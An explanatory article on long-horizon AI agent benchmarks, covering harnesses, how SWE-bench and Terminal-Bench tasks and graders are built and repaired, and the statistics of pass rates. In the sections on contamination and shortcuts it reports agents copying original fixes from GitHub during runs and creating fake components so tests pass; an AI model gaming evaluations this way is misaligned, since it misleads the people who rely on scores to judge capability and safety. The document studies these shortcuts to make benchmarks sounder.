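# Long-horizon benchmarks for AI agents, and why scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable

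## What is a long-horizon agent benchmark, and what is a harness?

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and a way to check whether a piece of software has done them. The software reads an instruction, then runs commands and edits files without help. The result is checked only after it stops. A benchmark is called long-horizon when its tasks take many steps, such as finding a fault in an unfamiliar code base or running a small research project.

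Earlier tests gave a language model one question and graded one answer. Agents are harder to test mainly because they change the state of their surroundings as they work, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows, according to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Two common benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real problem reports from popular Python projects, and Terminal-Bench, which gives them command-line tasks such as building the Linux kernel from source. Terminal-Bench 2.0, introduced in *Terminal-Bench* (2026), has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests.

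A language model cannot take a long-horizon benchmark by itself. It is a trained neural network that reads and produces text, and it cannot open a file or start a program. The software around it, called the harness, does that. The harness also supplies the prompt and the tools, carries out the model's requests, manages how much of the history the model sees, and handles stopping and retries. The benchmark score measures the performance of the agent, which is the model and harness together.

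### One run from start to finish

In an invented example task, a small Python project adds up invoices, and one of its twelve tests fails. Three lines at 0.333 each come to 0.99 instead of 1.00 because the code rounds every line before adding them. The instruction is "One test fails. Repair the code." A competent programmer would need perhaps ten minutes.

A run begins with the evaluation framework, the software that starts runs, enforces limits and collects grades. Harbor, from the team that made Terminal-Bench, is one example. A Harbor task is a directory with an instruction, a container and a test script. The container works like a small, isolated computer, with its own files, installed programs and network rules. It is the environment, and it holds the invoice project. The framework starts the container and the harness, then passes the instruction to the harness. Some harnesses run inside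 the container, while others run outside and send commands in.

Next the harness builds the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, does this. The prompt contains general instructions, which by default differ from model to model, and a list of tools with a description of each, such as a shell for running commands, a tool for keeping a plan, and perhaps web search. One message explains which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, and another gives the current directory. The sentence about the failing test comes last. Two harnesses given the same task and model will therefore send the model quite different text.

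The model now runs for the first time. It receives the prompt as tokens, which are fragments of text encoded as numbers, and produces new tokens that form either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. Here it produces a tool call to run the test suite. The call is only text, so nothing happens in the project until the harness reads it and executes the command. The command runs in the environment, and the output shows that eleven tests pass and one fails because it expected 1.00 but got 0.99.

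The harness appends this output to the prompt and sends it all to the model again. Bolin calls this cycle the agent loop. On the second pass the model requests the file with the rounding code, on the third an edit, and on the fourth another test run. The model retains nothing between passes except what the harness sends back, so what the harness keeps or drops matters a good deal.

For the invoice this hardly comes up. But Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, and the prompt grows with each of them. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens. The hundredth prompt then holds about 200,000 tokens, and the hundred prompts together hold

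2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 10 million.

The total grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the computation by caching: if a prompt begins the same way as the previous one, they reuse the earlier work, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Caching does not affect the other limit, the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. When the history nears a set threshold, Codex CLI compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version that may lose details. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, acknowledges that compaction can leave out why an earlier fix failed, and describes a new Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its older context.

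The run normally ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I moved the rounding to the total; all tests pass." It can also end when it reaches its budget, which is a limit on tokens, steps, money or time. Either piece of software can impose a budget. Harbor's own harness, Terminus 2, has a setting for the maximum number of turns, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task.

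The grader then checks whether the run succeeded. It may be a set of tests, a script, another model with a marking scheme, or a person. For the invoice, the framework runs the twelve tests on the files as the agent left them and ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that has written up Terminal-Bench 2.0, that benchmark's tests also check only the final state of the container, not the commands that led there. SWE-bench Verified requires the repair to make the failing test pass without breaking any that passed before. Under that rule, an agent that fixed the invoice total but broke the tax calculation would fail the task.

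### Two things that people call a harness

"Harness" has two established uses, which are easily confused. Anthropic calls the software that lets a model act the "agent harness", and the software that runs the test from end to end the "evaluation harness". Others just say "harness". Harbor's package page, for example, describes it as the "official harness" for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Harbor starts the runs, and the agent harnesses it can start include Claude Code and Codex CLI. If a developer writes that two models "ran in the same harness", this may mean only that Harbor launched both, and the agent harnesses could have been entirely different.

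The meaning of "agent" also varies. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard has separate columns for agents and models, but the entries in the agent column, such as Codex CLI, are harnesses. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls a harness a "scaffold". *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more broadly, describing a "system harness" that breaks big goals into tasks and hands them to several agents.

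From here on, "harness" means the software around the model and nothing else. The software that runs the test is the evaluation framework, and an agent is always a model plus a harness. A few harnesses will come up by name:

- ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a bare pattern from a 2022 research paper: the model writes down a thought, makes a tool call, reads the result and starts over.
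- mini-SWE-agent is a deliberately tiny harness from researchers behind SWE-bench, and it gives the model little beyond a shell.
- Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its own models, and many programmers use it for daily work.
- Codex CLI is OpenAI's counterpart, with public source code.
- OpenCode is an open-source harness for the terminal that accepts models from many developers.
- Pi is another open-source coding harness, small and not tied to one developer; Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* used it to drive openly available models in a benchmark of software tools.
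- Terminus 2 comes from the Terminal-Bench team and has a single tool, a live terminal session into which the model sends keystrokes.

Claude Code and Codex CLI are native harnesses, which developers ship for their own models. The others can serve as a common harness, which an evaluator uses for every model in a comparison.

### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

The length of a task can mean the time a person would need to complete it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that takes about two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a contractor. Someone who already knows the code would be quicker. From these times METR derives an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. According to METR, a thousand one-hour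 mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is long in METR's sense because each repair exposes the next fault.

Length can also mean the number of steps the agent takes. Steps are easy to count, but the count is hard to compare across benchmarks because it depends on the harness. In the invoice task, one harness might offer separate tools for reading a file, editing it and running the tests, which makes three steps. If the harness offers a plain shell instead, the model can do all three in one command.

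Another measure is how long the agent itself runs, but a longer run doesn't necessarily mean a more capable agent. In OpenAI's latency simulations for OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

A "four-hour task" is one that takes a person four hours, which is a poor guide to how long an agent will take. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a four-hour task in 48 minutes, and at ten times, in 24. This is partly because models produce code faster than people type it, but METR gives more weight to agents needing fewer actions. An agent often writes in one go what a person would write, run and rewrite, and it has to look up less. METR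 does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with the company serving the model and with the set-up. If a task includes a three-hour training job on a fixed machine, the agent still has to wait for it, as a person would. An agent that gets stuck may also use up its entire budget on something a person would finish quickly.

### Why the scores matter

Companies use agent scores to choose models. Anthropic says that whenever a stronger model comes out, teams with their own tests can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of work. Published scores are the obvious substitute for teams that have no tests. METR fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of successive models, and forecasters extend that curve to estimate when AI systems will manage a week or a month of work.

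The results also inform safety decisions. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It assessed those capabilities through expert evaluations and agent benchmarks in which the model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Similarly, the evaluations that Anthropic runs under its own safety policy include a METR report on the model Mythos 5.2, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For safety decisions, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high, and a clumsy harness lowers scores.

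The research group Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by pairs of model and harness, because the harness can change performance. Gorinova and colleagues go further and argue that coding benchmarks combine the model, harness and environment into one score that people then credit to the model. They work for Tessl, a vendor in this market, and may benefit if harnesses are seen as important, but their argument can be checked independently.

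ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its maintainer, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Those two runs also differ in reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, but this explains almost none of the gap. With effort at its maximum in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

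OpenAI's announcement reports the 99.9% for Astra and mentions the harness only in a footnote. The same row of the table lists 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the footnote covers only Astra. If the table listed 62.7% for Astra instead, Astra's lead over Opus 5 would shrink from 69.7 points to 32.5.

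## How are the tasks and their automatic checks made?

The twelve invoice tests are a good grader only if correct repairs pass them and wrong ones fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to whole tasks, counting a task as valid if its grader accepts every solution that does what the instruction asks and rejects all others. Benchmark builders rarely meet this standard on the first attempt. SWE-bench reuses bugs that programmers have already fixed, while Terminal-Bench uses tasks that contributors write for it. Both have gone through several rounds of repair, and some repairs moved scores by more than ten points.

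### Making one task

On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, users report faults as "issues" and programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", usually with new tests. The original SWE-bench (2023) took resolved issues from 12 Python projects and the pull requests that closed them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent gets the issue text as its instruction and the code from just before the fix as its starting point, and the human fix is the reference solution. The tests from the pull request, which the agent doesn't see, are used to grade its work. As in the invoice example, the tests that failed before the fix must now pass, and the others must not break.

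Reusing a project's existing issues and tests takes little work, but nobody wrote them to serve as a benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that maintainers and contributors often work out a change in long discussions, then write tests to check that specific change. An agent that has only the issue text may solve the problem correctly and still fail those tests.

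Terminal-Bench starts from proposals instead. Terminal-Bench-Science, an offshoot led by Stanford researchers, collects tasks from scientists' own work, such as image reconstruction, model fitting and theorem proving. Reviewers approved 464 of its 920 proposals, contributors built 386 tasks, and 70 were included in version 0.1. Domain experts judged whether each task was realistic science, and technical reviewers inspected the tests. Reviewers also rejected tasks that the best current systems solve easily. The top score of 30.0%, by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, therefore depends partly on how hard the reviewers chose to make the set.

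A task's instruction needs enough detail that the hidden tests don't check for anything unexpected, but not so much that it gives away the solution. The engineers who worked for Dan and colleagues followed the rule that an instruction must state every behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution produces it. One task asked for a scanner of installed macOS applications. The instruction said to use the folder name when an application's name was unreadable, so two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After the engineers added that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems tested solved the task, which no agent had solved before.

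Next the builders freeze the environment, normally as a container image with fixed versions of all the software. A task can still break if it depends on something outside the container. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) mention a Terminal-Bench 1.0 task that involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

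The task itself is then checked by confirming that the reference solution passes the tests and an empty solution fails them. Every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2 meets both conditions. These checks catch broken containers and tests that check nothing, but they miss subtler faults. Suppose the invoice tests call a function named "round_total" because the original programmer happened to write one. The task meets both conditions, but its tests reject every correct repair that uses another name.

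That kind of fault shows up only when someone else solves the task. Dan and colleagues gave each set of rewritten instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the rewrite only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, the team tried candidate tasks with strong agents and with agents set up to cheat.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro V2

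OpenAI first tried to fix SWE-bench in 2024 by hiring 93 developers to screen 1,699 of its tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious fault. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague instructions and 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions. In one task, the issue was about a setting that the software ignored, but the test required a warning whose exact wording the maintainers had settled on later, in a discussion the agent could not see. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

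GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Easier tasks could have caused this rise, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty and found that pass rates had risen there too. Verified does lean towards short tasks. Reviewers estimated that 196 of its 500 tasks would take a developer under 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether flaws in the benchmark were causing the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The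 rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, since OpenAI reviewed tasks that a good model kept failing. Even so, 16% is large compared with the 19% of tasks that the best models fail. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The changes are larger, often across several files, and people wrote out the requirements in full. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited Pro as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken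 and withdrew its recommendation of Pro about five months after making it.

SWE-Bench Pro V2, from a team at Scale AI and Reflection AI, followed in October 2026. Two model-assisted audits flagged faults, and 23 engineers judged every one in 404 hours of work. A final review then covered the whole set. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table uses the categories of Dan and colleagues and counts each task once, under its main fault.

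| Fault in SWE-Bench Pro | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading set-up or container decides the result | 228 | 19 | correct solutions fail |
| Tests require something the instruction leaves out | 119 | 22 | correct solutions fail |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | correct solutions fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | incomplete solutions pass |
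| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | task is too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |

Together these make up 480 of 731 tasks, or 66%, more than double OpenAI's estimate. But OpenAI counted tasks it considered broken, while the 480 are tasks that were repaired. Many of the repairs in the first row only narrowed a test script to stop it running a whole project's tests, and most of those in the second were short additions to the instruction.

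The fourth row reflects the engineers' decision not to rewrite tests to fit the instructions. They also generally did not write new tests, so they had to remove nearly every task with weak tests. In one of these tasks, an agent could add a cache that stored nothing and still pass.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired set. Each task is solved by at least one leading system, so none is impossible. One of the two audits looked for faults by examining the failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. That could favour those two models slightly, because the audit was less likely to notice a fault that causes only other models to fail. The full set now barely separates the best systems. Dan and colleagues also publish a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

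### Terminal-Bench and its versions

Snorkel AI lists these releases, and there is now a 4.1 as well:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | first release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | harder tasks, more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | new tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others repaired |

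Careful checking before release did not keep faulty tasks out of version 2.0. Its makers had put the tasks through human review, checks by language models and attempts to exploit the graders. Within months there were more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper's audit found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, some with more than one kind. In 16, the tests did not match the instruction. One test required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction never mentioned. Twelve tasks depended on something outside the container that had changed since release. Eight had problems with the environment, often too little memory or time for a correct solution to finish reliably.

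Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both the old and the repaired version. Scores shifted by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Most of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, because agents had already been solving them but failing the original tests. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version, since most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them to solve often and some repairs made the tests stricter.

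Much of the audit was automatic. One agent gathered evidence on each task, a second looked for faults, and a third reran the reference solution and challenged the verdict. Measured against the final list of 28 repaired tasks, the system had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which implies that it flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because its reports helped to create that list. The system is useful for deciding which tasks people should check first. Users also helped, and Terminal-Bench (2026) traces 11 of the 28 fixes to earlier work by Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

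For 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the removed tasks had public solutions, two made models refuse, two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two had become too easy because every model in the latest generation solved them in five out of five attempts. Removing easy tasks lowers scores even when no agent has changed. An agent that solves 25 of 74 tasks scores 33.8%. If two tasks that it always solves are removed, it solves 23 of 72 and scores 31.9%.

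Users can now tell from the version number how to treat old results. If the first digit changes, the tasks or the environment have changed, and every agent must be run again. If only the second changes, the grader has changed, and the saved output only needs to be regraded. If only the third changes, old results are still valid. Scores on 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.

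### When a recorded result is wrong

Tests can fail correct work when they check for things the instruction doesn't mention. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the instruction never gives, so most correct solutions crash before the tests start. In another, the tests cover three issues that the original programmer fixed at once, but the instruction describes only one of them. OpenAI found that of the 138 tasks it audited, 35.5% had tests tied to implementation details and 18.8% had tests for features the instruction didn't ask for.

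Tests that are too loose pass incomplete work. If the invoice tests checked only the one invoice from the report, an agent could correct that total without fixing the rounding fault. Loose tests are easier to miss because a pass doesn't prompt complaints. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, the investigating agents named weak coverage as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers named it in 9.4%.

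A model may also have seen the solution during training. This is what people usually mean by contamination, and it is hard to avoid with public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how often this happened, so the experiment shows that the models had seen some tasks but not how much this affected their scores.

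Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only", which was not in the instructions. The model's reasoning included a note that Django, the software it was working on, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. An equally skilled model that had not learned this in training would have failed. Narrow tests therefore lower scores unevenly, giving an advantage to models that have already seen the answer.

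SWE-Bench Pro seems less affected by memorization. In OpenAI's tests, no model could recite a complete fix from it. But its projects are also public, and their fixes are older than the models being tested, so the models may have been trained on them, and the repairs in V2 don't address this.

Finally, an agent can find the answer during the run. The fix for a SWE-bench task is usually still on GitHub, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) checked how often agents retrieved it. In the paper's first runs on SWE-bench Verified, agents had web access. Agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the original fix in 312 of 439 runs (71%), while agents using Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of those 312 runs, the agent cited the number of the task's original issue or pull request in 152 and edited a file after retrieving the fix in 310.

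Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This gap is only a rough measure of how much copying helped, because agents may look things up more on some tasks than on others. The bigger problem is that the model families differed in how often they copied, so a ranking of models with network access would have partly reflected copying.

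Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from those runs. They then enforced the offline rule through the network instead of the prompt, so that an agent could reach only the model and a local store of software packages. Every pass rate they report comes from runs under this block. Because of the block, they dropped eight tasks whose tests need a public web service, and had to install in advance a search program that OpenCode normally downloads.

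SWE-Bench Pro shows more clearly how much a score falls when a model can't look up the answers. While preparing V2, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so it could evidently do two thirds of the copied tasks on its own. The other 114 are worth almost 16 points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the group Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the project history.

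Terminal-Bench 3.0, by contrast, left the internet open. Its team argues that agents best show what they can do when they have all their tools. It tells agents not to look for solutions to the particular task, and calls this instruction "surprisingly effective". That is hard to reconcile with Liu and Han's 71%. The difference may be partly because tasks written for a benchmark have no old pull request to find, and some models may follow such an instruction better than others. Still, two of the tasks removed for 4.0 had public solutions, so open internet access needs continued monitoring even with new tasks.

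Agents can still take shortcuts when the network is blocked. In a few SWE-Bench Pro runs, agents that could not download a missing component created a fake one outside the code they were meant to submit. Those runs passed when the grader ran in the agent's own container. V2 copies only the submitted changes into a fresh container and grades them there, which made the runs with fakes fail. This method would not catch a fake inside the submitted code, so the team also inspects the code. Terminal-Bench 3.0 uses a separate grading container too.

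### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Many of these faults were known before the latest repairs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, based on a study of 17 popular benchmarks and earlier reports of their problems. The checklist distinguishes "task validity", which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, from "outcome validity", which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.

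For task validity, the main items are:

- The instruction states the versions of tools and packages, and the evaluation stops if an outside service goes down.
- The environment is frozen at release, and nothing from one task remains when the next begins.
- The agent has no access to the correct answers.
- People have verified the answers and the set-up, and preferably an automatic solver shows that the task works.
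- The builders look into odd results from trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

The items for outcome validity depend on the grader:

- For written answers, it accepts different wordings of the right answer and gives no credit for guessing or for listing every possibility.
- If the grader is a language model, the builders have evidence that it is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people.
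- For code, people have checked the tests, the builders have measured how much of the code they cover, and the results do not vary at random.
- When the grader inspects the final state of a system, it allows every acceptable end state and also looks for unwanted changes elsewhere.

A third part of the checklist covers reporting. Zhu and colleagues applied the whole checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weak reporting in all ten. In the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow to be changed. The right response is to leave the booking alone, so an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, inadequate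 testing had inflated scores by 31 points.

The checklist can also guide a benchmark while in development. Zhu and colleagues used it on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. A more recent example is *Automating ML for Science* (2026), in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. It keeps the final test data from the working agent, has a separate agent compute the score, and has another inspect every run for attempts to game the evaluation. Measured against the checklist, its main gap is that no human researchers have tried the same tasks.

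## What does a pass rate measure, and how precisely?

A pass rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks, so an agent that passes 18 of 30 tasks scores 60%. The figure is exact for those runs, but people usually read it as an estimate of how often the agent would pass tasks of that kind. Even with sound tasks and graders, that estimate could be off because another 30 tasks might be harder or easier, and because the same agent might do differently on a second try.

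### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. If an agent attempts each task once, and the tasks are an independent sample of the work in question, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the pass rate as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For 60% on 30 tasks this gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 points. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the plausible range runs from 42% to 78%. For 75% on 500 tasks the standard error is about 2 points, and the range is 71% to 79%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

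The formula understates the uncertainty when tasks come in groups, such as several from one project, because an agent that struggles with one will often struggle with the rest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a "clustered" version for this case. Neither version accounts for errors made by faulty graders.

FrontierHarness Eval, which the company Runta released in September 2026, illustrates how imprecise a pass rate from 30 tasks is. It compares nine harnesses in twelve configurations, all with the model Kimi K3. The 360 runs come to 30 per configuration, apparently one per task, since Runta counts 19 passed tasks for Claude Code's 63.3%. Codex came first with 66.7% (20 tasks), and OpenCode and Hermes came last with 50.0% (15 tasks). Each score has a standard error of about 9 points. If the scores were independent, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of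 about 12.5 points, and the 16.7-point gap between first and last would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The launch announcement by Dai (2026) nevertheless cites Codex's pass rate in recommending it to people who don't want to think about the choice.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two scores on the same tasks are not really independent, because an easy task helps both agents and a broken one hurts both. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at each task separately. In this invented example, agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks:

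| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60 | 10 |
| A fails | 2 | 28 |

A scores 70% and B scores 62%. If they had attempted different sets of tasks, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be luck. But they had the same result on 88 tasks, which therefore say nothing about which agent is better. Only the other 12 matter. With b tasks that only A passes and c that only B passes, the standard error of the difference is

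√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

which is 3.4 points here. McNemar's exact test treats the 12 tasks like coin tosses. A fair coin would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, 3.9% of the time, which is just under the customary 5% threshold for significance.

If each FrontierHarness task had one run, no two of the twelve configurations differ significantly by the same test, whatever the task-by-task results are. No gap in the table is larger than the five tasks between Codex and OpenCode. The evidence for a difference between those two would be strongest if Codex passed all 15 tasks that OpenCode passed, plus five more. Even that result would not be significant, because a fair coin splits 5 to 0 in one direction or the other 6.25% of the time.

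Pairing also shows how few tasks separate the leading agents on an old benchmark. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all fail the same 51, so they can differ only on the other 164. Averaging several runs per task makes a paired comparison more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a single 50% score at 4 percentage points. Pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error of the difference between two scores to 1 or 2 points.

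### Running the same set-up again

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token. Runs can still differ at temperature 0, where the model is supposed to always choose the likeliest token, because servers batch requests differently from one moment to the next, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which of two close tokens ranks first.

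Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this rerun variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three open models, two small harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the set-up. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, and temperature 0 did not reduce it. In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B began two runs with the same 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Neither harness compacted the history, so these figures exclude any variation that compaction adds.

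Repeating runs reduces this kind of error but not the error from having a limited set of tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates the two in a formula for the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = (σ² + w / R) / N.

N is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task. σ² measures how much the tasks differ in their chance of success, p, and w is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures how unpredictable the result of a run is on average. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. With one run per task, the formula reduces to the simple one above.

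In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times, in two sessions of four. It passed 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. It failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 tasks had mixed results. The estimated standard deviation between sessions was 1.0 percentage point. The simple formula, which treats the 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points. That overstates the uncertainty for a repeat of the same tasks and understates it for new tasks, since the 512 runs cover only 128 tasks. Applied to the study's figures, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 3 points for new tasks of the same kind.

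Rerun variation can also be described by the share of tasks that flip, meaning they pass in one run and fail in the other. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, tested them with and without a simulated user who gives feedback only after a first attempt fails, so the set-up for first attempts was identical in both conditions. At temperature 0, the first-attempt result flipped on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another. Liu and Han found a typical rate of 13% on the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks.

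If FrontierHarness's task results flip between runs at that 13% rate, rerun variation alone would give each score a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The best and worst of twelve copies of the same harness would then differ by about 15 points on average, compared with 16.7 points for the twelve configurations actually tested.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies a single task in much greater depth. The agent receives a program that predicts whether US flights will leave late, and tries to improve it. The score is the chance that the delivered program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. Three harnesses (Pi, OpenCode and Hermes) were each paired with two models, and each pairing was run 52 times. After runs that broke the task's rules were removed, the six average scores ranged from 0.7361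 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107.

A team that ran two of these harnesses three times each with the same model would therefore often pick the wrong one. The harness with the lower average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible three-run comparisons. Telling the harnesses apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. The task was sensitive enough to register real progress, since every run that followed the rules beat the starting program. Keeping the best of three runs raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as the whole spread between pairings.

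### What detecting a difference costs

Halving the difference to be detected between two agents quadruples the number of runs needed. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 5-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes two full runs of each agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Thirty-six runs of 500 tasks are 18,000 attempts per agent, and the result still applies only to those 500 tasks.

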